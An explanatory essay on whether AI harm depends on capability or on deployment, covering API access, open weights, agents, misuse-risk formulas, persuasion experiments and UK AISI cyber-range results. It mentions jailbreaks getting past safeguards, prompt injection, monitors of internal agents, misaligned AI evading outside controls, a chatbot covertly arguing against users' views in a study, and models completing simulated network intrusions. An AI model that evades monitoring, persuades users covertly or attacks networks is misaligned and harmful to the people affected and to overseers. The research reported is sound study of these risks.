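# Does AI Harm Depend on Capability or on Deployment? API Access Compared with Open Consumer and Agent Tools

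## How does an AI model reach people, and where can harm be prevented?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns from large amounts of data and can then write text and code, analyse images and do many other tasks. The company that trains a model decides how people will reach it. It may keep the model for its own staff, rent it to software developers, build it into a chatbot or publish it for anyone to download, and each choice leaves the company with a different amount of control.

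People who want to reduce harm from AI disagree about where to act. Some would limit how capable models become, while others would restrict who may use them or change how companies design products. A regulator who thinks harm follows from capability will write rules for training and testing, while one who thinks it follows from use will ask for identity checks, safer default settings or warnings. A company with a limited safety budget faces the same choice. Choosing the wrong measure can leave a harm unaddressed, since capping future models doesn't help someone misled by a current chatbot, and improving that chatbot doesn't stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

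Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he thinks Anthropic's standards fall far short of what a race to superintelligence would require.

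### Capability, access and product design

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, regardless of what the company allows. Developers can lower it on purpose, as OpenAI did when it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*).

Access means who may use the model, and on what terms. Product design covers everything around the model in the product, such as the interface, memory, warnings and tools. Design can greatly affect how much harm a model can do. For example, a model that only writes text in a chat window can suggest a command that deletes files, but the same model can run that command if it is connected to tools as an agent that takes actions over many steps.

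Deployment consists of access, product design, and safeguards. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring. A model that refuses to explain an attack may still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak, a request worded to get past the safeguards, brings it out.

Society can also prevent harm after a model reaches its users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces a chain from a system's development through its spread and use to an initial harm and then a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write emails tailored to a company's staff, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. The developer could have trained the model to refuse, or the provider could have closed the account. Without any control over AI, the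 manufacturer could also have trained its staff, limited who may open sensitive files, or planted false documents among the real ones.

### Capability is not the same as training scale

Lawmakers often measure AI models by training scale, the number of computing operations used to train them, because they can count it. Greater scale still raises capability, but it has become a less reliable guide to how capable a model is. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns patterns from a huge body of data) took 90 to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also get large gains from later stages, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls over time. Bernardi and colleagues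 cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million in computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a company's offer two years later of the same performance for a tenth of that.

The leading laboratories disagree about how much of a model's ability pre-training still explains. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge as pre-training improves and that later techniques mostly draw them out. He tracks this with a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

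The figures support Kaplan's objection. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared loss with scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have applied to it before the more capable o3. Measuring capability itself is more direct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on one scale without assuming anything about how ability grows with computation.

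### Three meanings of "open"

A chatbot may be open in the sense that anyone can sign up. The company still holds the model and can close the account.

For an AI system to be open source, people must have the right to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, according to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that many AI firms advertise openness but meet only some of these conditions.

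Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run or modify the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some open-weight models are not open source, since a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private or restrict use by licence.

An agent framework is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. It can be open source even when the model stays on a company's servers. For example, many people run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on their own computers but connect it to a model hosted by a company.

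### The routes from a company to its users

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. When assessing harm, it also helps to consider who builds the product on top of the model. The order below runs roughly from most to least controlled.

An AI model is first used inside the company that developed it, which can log what the model does, alter it and shut it down without consulting a customer. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, and that its live monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 of their decisions. Outsiders learn about internal use mainly from what the company publishes.

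When a provider shares a model with vetted partners, it knows who is using it. If the provider hosts the model, it can inspect requests, adjust the safeguards for each partner and end the arrangement. If it hands over the weights instead, they can leak. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to researchers on request, and the weights leaked online within a week.

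An API lets a developer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, partly so that it could respond to misuse. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane calls the general approach structured access, in which people use a model without receiving a copy of it, under conditions the provider can enforce. The provider sees the requests and answers, can update the model or narrow the permitted uses, and can cut off a developer who breaks the rules. But the provider may know little about the developer's customers or what happens to an answer once it leaves the API.

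A company that offers its model through its own chatbot or agent has more control over the product's design than an API provider, but less over who uses the model. It builds the whole product, so it can see the conversation, redesign the interface for everyone in one update, and disable a feature or an account. However, it usually accepts anyone who signs up.

When a third party's agent calls the API, the model provider shares control with the user and the maker of the agent's framework. The provider sees what the framework sends, including any tool results, and can change the model or revoke the API key. The framework's maker and the user decide which files, accounts and commands the agent can use. If the provider cuts the agent off, the user may be able to connect it to another company's model.

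Developers have the least control over models whose weights they publish. They cannot see private use, force anyone to install a fix or recall the copies. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a barrier for casual abusers but not for determined ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can easily disable external filters. The developer's best opportunity to prevent harm therefore comes before publication. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful training examples resists later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. They also describe the benefits of open weights, including the freedom to adapt a model to a neglected language and to keep sensitive data on one's own machines.

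Downloading a model does not give someone a working system, though. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, which also depends on their resources and on how easy the model is to use. For example, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model at once and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommended running them on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems need. Few individuals own that much hardware, but they can rent time from someone who does.

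### A simple account of misuse

A rough sum shows what each kind of restriction can do:

expected harm = people with access × share who try to misuse the model × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000,000 people hold accounts, 1 in 10,000 of them is malicious, and each malicious user makes one attempt, which does $100,000 of damage if it succeeds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

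| Situation | Attackers | Chance of success | Incidents | Damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaker model, open sign-up | 100 | 2% | 2 | $200,000 |
| Stronger model, open sign-up | 100 | 10% | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| Stronger model, vetting removes 90% of attackers | 10 | 10% | 1 | $100,000 |
| Stronger model, public weights, same number of users | 100 | 10% | 10 | $1,000,000 |

In this example, vetting reduces the danger by more than the stronger model increases it. If the weights are public, vetting excludes nobody, because an attacker who fails the check can download a copy of the model.

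Vetting also turns away honest users, which the table doesn't show. Of the million account holders, 999,900 are honest. If the checks reject 5% of them, blocking 90 attackers also denies access to about 50,000 honest people. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They favour restricting capabilities only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted restriction is available.

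The 90 excluded attackers may still try with an older model. If it gives each of them a 2% chance of success, they cause 1.8 incidents on average, and the total under vetting is 2.8 instead of 1. Analysts therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and other technology. All 100 attackers would have caused an average of 2 incidents with the older model, so the stronger one adds 8 under open sign-up and 0.8 under vetting. Any single company's restrictions prevent less harm when attackers have better alternatives.

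Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put the comparison into a formula for novices attempting large-scale harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected damage, a is the number of attempts and D is the damage from each success. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds after investing time t, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attackers. Subtracting the value of R in a world without the model gives the harm the model adds.

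This formula counts safeguards as lost time. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can get five a day from an unprotected model, so the work takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who would quit after a month gives up before then. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if a patient expert can get past it.

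### Harm without an attacker

The formula for accidental harm is shorter because nobody has to intend the harm. Total harm is users × rate of harm per user × damage per case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot's bad advice seriously harms 1 in 50,000 of the same million users, which gives 20 cases. Removing 90 criminals would barely change that number. A design change that halves the rate would reduce it to 10, but if the improved product then grew to 100 million users, the total would rise to 1,000.

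Greater capability can increase or reduce total harm. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but people may respond by trusting it with more important work, where each mistake can do more harm.

### Where the sums go wrong

In practice, changing one factor in the multiplication also changes others. A stronger model attracts more users, and probably more attackers, but it also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simplifying assumptions are false. They treat the number of attempts as fixed and each attempt as independent, but one published jailbreak can raise every attacker's odds of success at once. In their illustrative simulation, risk passed the acceptable limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A provider with an API could use those months to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

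Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage for nine kinds of cyberattack. In their models, the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Even so, the variation means that anyone planning access controls has weak evidence on how many attackers there are to keep out. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

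An average can also hide the most important case. One incident that costs $1 billion does more damage than 1,000 incidents at $100,000 each, and a company that has never seen a billion-dollar incident has little data for estimating the probability of one. Low marginal risk also doesn't ensure that total risk stays low across a whole industry. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable by itself, can compound over successive releases into a large one.

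## Can a model be safe or dangerous apart from how it is used?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests lowers an attacker's chance of success only if the model can tell the attacker's request from an honest one. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that it usually can't. They were objecting to an assumption they found throughout the field, that testers can learn whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. Companies relied on this assumption when they tested models for dangerous answers before release, and so did lawmakers who looked for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes risky.

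### Why a model can't recognise a phishing email

In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. The linked page or attached file makes the message criminal, and the criminal doesn't need to show it to the model. The model therefore gets the same request from a criminal as from a marketing department, and it will write some phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails for anyone.

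Better refusal training doesn't solve this, because the attacker makes a request that the model should accept from almost everybody, without using a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the danger is real. In their own small tests, models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to individuals.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and propaganda. Most questions someone would ask while developing a biological weapon concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

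They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where an attacker uses its output. An email scanner can check the link in a phishing email, which the model never received, and it also works on phishing emails that people write. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

### Exceptions, and the price of refusing everyone

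The essay is about misuse, which it takes to include students using chatbots to do their homework. It says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. It leaves out people's reliance on bad legal or medical advice, where it says studying the model makes sense. If a chatbot gets facts about an election wrong, a tester can discover that without knowing who will ask.

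Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions even within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever requests them, so a model needs no further context to refuse. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. Many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a reasonable trade-off because it gives up far less than refusing to write any emails would.

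Their correction matters for the whole argument, because it shows that a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model can't tell honest requests from malicious ones. Refusing them all does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the share of requests that are malicious, H is the extra harm from answering a malicious one, and B is the benefit lost by refusing an honest one.

If 1 email request in 10,000 is malicious, H is $1,000 and B is $1, refusing every request prevents 10 cents of harm per request but loses about a dollar of benefit. The result can be different for a specialised question about a dangerous virus. If only 1 in 1,000,000 people who ask it is malicious, but the answer gives that person an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, H is $10 million. Refusing then prevents $10 of harm per request, which is worthwhile if answering an honest user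 is worth less than that. These numbers are invented, and estimates for biology would be very uncertain. Still, a severe enough harm can justify building refusal into the model itself, even though refusing is not worthwhile in the phishing example.

### What a provider can learn from an account

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that closed models are safer in one respect, because the provider can monitor requests and identify malicious users afterwards. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may also have evidence of a real attack. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people.

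An account's history is more informative than a single request. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and a phisher's account is twice as likely as an honest one to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account is a phisher's is only about 1 in 5,000. Each further request doubles the odds if the requests are independent evidence, so after 20 requests the odds are about 105 to 1 that the user is a phisher. Real requests from one account resemble each other, so the evidence builds up more slowly, and a criminal can spread the work over many accounts.

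In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had no reliable evidence of how well providers' monitoring worked, because companies disclosed so little about it. They proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This rule would cover a company that rents out an open-weight model but would do nothing about a copy running on a criminal's own machine.

### O'Keefe's reply

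Cullen O'Keefe, now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, responded to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024), agreeing with several of its points and rejecting others. He thinks safety is sometimes a property of the model, in the sense that changing the model is sometimes the sensible way to prevent harm. At other times it makes more sense to change the system around the model or the setting in which people use it. Deciding which to change takes judgement, and he sees no use in blanket statements that rule out either approach.

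The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that no one can answer a safety question by studying a model alone, while O'Keefe discusses where to intervene. A developer who cannot predict which users will do harm may still have good reason to remove material on pathogens from the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that testing and aligning models is not useless, but unlike O'Keefe, they start from a presumption that defences against misuse belong outside the model.

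Later technical work mostly supports deciding case by case. *Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what models will do, sorts the available controls into changes to the training data, changes to the model's internal workings, and filters on its inputs, outputs and actions. Each can fail in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. It also says that no control has solved the problem of a model combining pieces of harmless knowledge into something its developer tried to leave out.

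### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers dealt with a similar question long before chatbots existed. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. AI developers do "upstream" safety work when they test a general model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control.

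The main example is a humanoid robot, which needs different protections in different workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

Engineers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will be installed, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and the analysis has to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

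For the same reason, McDermid and colleagues are cautious about developers' lists of dangerous capabilities. For example, Google DeepMind set a warning level for models that can acquire resources and run more copies of themselves. McDermid and colleagues reply that an autonomous model might cause great harm, or it might produce pictures of cats or help find signs of cancer. They also note that traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas jailbreaks in developers' tests succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the model is doing.

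Upstream testing is still useful because it can reveal a general weakness, such as poor performance in conditions unlike the training data. Product engineers can then work out the consequences. For a self-driving car, that may mean checking whether a system trained on French roads can read German signs.

Knowing how AI systems were built also shows whether two protections are independent. Suppose a company uses one AI system to check another, and each misses 10% of dangerous outputs. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous outputs get past both. If they miss the same outputs because they were trained on the same data, 10% do. An engineer who looks only at the finished product may not notice the difference.

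McDermid and colleagues would divide regulation between industry regulators and a national AI regulator. A shipping regulator, for example, would assess AI that plans voyages, while the national regulator would handle direct uses of general models, such as election interference, and failures that could affect many industries at once. They see upstream safety as contributing to downstream safety and as a concern in its own right.

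### *AI as Normal Technology* and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. This time they describe a whole phishing operation, in which the attacker scans social media, picks employees to target, writes to them and uses the passwords they give away. A model may help with several of these steps, but the plan that connects them is in the attacker's own program, which the model has no access to.

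They consider giving the model access to its user's personal data so that it could judge intentions better. But that would break a basic rule of computer security, that a system should have no more access than its task requires, and it would give thieves another way to reach the data. They would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and operating systems, and train staff. For biological weapons, they would focus on screening purchases of the necessary materials. They credit alignment with making models less biased and hindering casual attackers.

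The essay extends the argument to misaligned AI, a system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. It argues that the defences that protect a company from criminals should also help against such a system. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disputes this. It accepts that outside controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. It compares them to spam filters, which are enough against ordinary criminals but nearly useless against a determined intelligence service. A spy agency also tries to make sure that its own employees are loyal, rather than relying on computer security alone.

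This is a good objection to relying on outside defences against a hostile AI, if one ever becomes that capable. It doesn't weaken the phishing argument, because even a perfectly loyal model lacks the information it would need to refuse a criminal's innocent-looking request.

Another critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that the pair's policy of strengthening society's defences may be right, but for the opposite reason, that AI is not normal. It considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, since AI would only have to lower the skill required. It also complains that the 2025 essay does nothing about this risk, which is too harsh because the essay proposes screening purchases. But screening has to work almost everywhere, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. Refusing to answer honest questions may be justified to prevent this kind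 of harm.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but concluded that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they acknowledge that attackers are not held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They oppose making restriction the main defence because it depends on a single barrier and open-weight models are only months behind the advanced ones.

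They also admit that the US government has done little to build the defences they want, which is a serious weakness in practice. A hospital with outdated software is still vulnerable, even though the hospital is in principle the best place to stop an attack. A developer can change one model for all its users in a single update, while thousands of hospitals and schools would each need money and staff to improve their defences.

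### When one model does the whole job

The phishing argument depends on the model having information about only part of the crime. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves described a system that would have much more, because it would gather details from social media, write the email, take over the account, copy the data out and hide its traces. They wanted testers to give early warning of such a system so that potential victims could prepare.

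An agent that does all this can see the malicious link, the stolen password and the copied files. The suspicious steps also accumulate within one session, as they do over the history of an account. For cyberattacks, the strongest models of 2026 are closer to this case than to the email writer, because as agents they can run commands on a network, read the results and choose the next step. Little has changed for a marketing email, a news summary or a basic laboratory question, because a more capable model may draw better inferences from a short request but can't recover facts that the user left out.

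| Request | What decides whether it is harmful | Does the model have that information? |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email about a deadline | What is behind the link | No |
| Summarise a news story accurately | The context someone adds later | No |
| Make a sexual image of a child | The image itself | Yes |
| Break into a network and copy its files | Whether the owner gave permission | Much of the context, but often not the permission |

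As the last row shows, even a whole-task agent may not know whether a user has permission. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and a tester's commands can look the same as an attacker's. An attacker can also claim to have permission. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking a user's identity or employer, which is harder to fake. The same model could then help a verified tester and refuse an unverified user. This makes the terms of access the decisive safeguard, and it works only while someone controls who can use the model.

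Attackers can also hide the context again by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and sending them to separate sessions or different models. But they then have to plan the attack, carry results from one step to the next and notice errors themselves, which is much of the work a capable agent would have done for them. A model that refuses the whole job is therefore less useful to criminals, even if it still answers the pieces. Skilled attackers lose the least, and *AI Security Policy*, a paper that also favours dealing with misuse downstream, points out that they can turn to open models, whose behaviour is unconstrained.

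Refusals make more sense for agents than for systems that only write text, since an agent carries out the harmful act itself. O'Keefe has moved toward this view. In his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, he describes a proposal he made with several colleagues that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law for the people they work for. Such an agent could refuse to empty a bank account with a stolen password. But it would still write the friendly email that persuaded the victim to reveal the password, if asked only for that.

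## Does harm grow as models become more capable?

Greater capability increases the risk of some harms more than others. In hacking, recent models can complete whole attacks that earlier ones could not. In political persuasion, post-training has mattered more than model size, and even a very persuasive model can only influence people who will talk politics with it. Researchers have less evidence on whether a model's knowledge helps novices succeed in a biology laboratory.

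### Does a bigger model persuade better?

If persuasive power grew quickly with training scale, the owners of the largest models would gain an advantage in shaping public opinion, and a limit on scale would restrain them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues and 19 models. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

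Bigger models did persuade better. Each tenfold increase in training computation went with a gain of 1.59 points, which gives a simple rule:

extra persuasion = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. The gain per tenfold increase was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, when they gave open models of different sizes identical chat training. They found no reliable relationship with scale among the companies' finished models, each of which had its own undisclosed training.

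Comparing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o helps explain why. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. The two versions had the same estimated scale but differed in post-training, the training that follows pre-training. By the rule above, gaining 3.5 points through scale alone would take about 160 times the computation. The newer GPT-4o also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

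Developers choose how to post-train a model before the public uses it and can choose differently for the next version, so post-training is distinct from both scale and access. A cap on training computation would treat both versions of GPT-4o alike, and checking users' identities would not make either version less persuasive. But persuasiveness is still a capability, and post-training increased it. The experiments are therefore evidence against using scale to measure this danger, but they do not show how much harm a more persuasive model would do.

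*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and also found large differences in how persuasive they were. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. As a group, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

### Training a small model to persuade

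Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment produced no reliable gain. For the other method, they used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

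The reward model added 2.32 points on average to the open models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of this size can run on a laptop, so a limit on large models would not prevent this kind of persuasion.

But the small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's API. A propagandist who copied their method would depend on a company that could see the work and close the account. Using an open model to score the replies might avoid that, but the propagandist would still need records of how thousands of real people had changed their minds.

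Telling models to argue with facts and evidence also raised their effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, while moral appeals and a technique that human canvassers use did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1, even when the researchers trained models on participants' ages, politics and stated reasons.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims became less accurate as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The newer version's claims were accurate less often than the older version's, by about 12.5 percentage points.

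False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Staff from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, took part in the research. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts.

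Larger models did less of this particular harm, other things being equal. Among the open models with identical chat training, larger ones were more accurate as well as more persuasive. Someone who hears a better argument with fewer errors is not obviously worse off, so a rise in persuasiveness isn't necessarily a rise in harm.

### AI against expert persuaders

The June 2026 experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people rather than comparing models of different sizes. They leave the earlier finding on scale unchanged, but they show how persuasive AI had already become. Across 18,978 conversations, AI beat every group of human persuaders, leading ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions and had paid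 time to prepare.

AI's lead came largely from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

How persuasive a chatbot is therefore depends partly on product design. A company can shorten or slow its chatbot's replies without changing the model, although that would make the chatbot less useful for people who want a full answer quickly. These limits would not restrain anyone running an open model.

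The effect was on behaviour as well as opinion. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Repeated conversations might make these effects last, but the experiments didn't test that.

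### Getting people to have the conversation

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to someone about politics and were paid for it, whereas a campaign first has to find people willing to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A better model mainly helps with acceptance.

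*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change the political views of users who have not chosen to have a political argument. For eight weeks, 3,160 people had access to a chatbot. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

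The 21 points are not comparable with the figures from the earlier experiments, which used a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the groups matters more, because it suggests that experiments in which everyone has a persuasive conversation overstate how much a chatbot can persuade people who came for help with something else. But the result concerns one policy, and a covert chatbot might have more chances to persuade people about a subject that comes up more often.

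A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gets 200,000 voters to have an open conversation and changes the answers of 21% of them, or 42,000 people. A chatbot that 20 million voters already use would change 200,000 answers with a covert effect of only 1%. The company behind a popular chatbot could therefore have more influence than a campaign with a better persuader. But even the 1-point effect is uncertain, because groups of about 1,000 people are barely large enough to distinguish a shift that small from none.

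Large persuasive effects have yet to appear outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the writer Karthik Tadepalli looked for signs that the strong laboratory results had carried over into real life and concluded that they had not. This is good evidence against a dramatic change in public opinion but weaker evidence against small changes, since a shift of a point or two in an election would be hard to trace to any single cause. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations.

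### Breaking into a network

Capability has had a much clearer effect in hacking. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent tries to carry out an entire attack after gaining initial access. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps and about 20 hours for a human professional, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

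In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version doubled the success rate and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a full range, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the progress was not limited to one family of models.

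AISI then built a series of harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks | Median cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
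| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

Zero Energy represents the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Nobody planted a way in, and the models started with a connection to the network but no login. They had to obtain the secret that would give them control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) recounts how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

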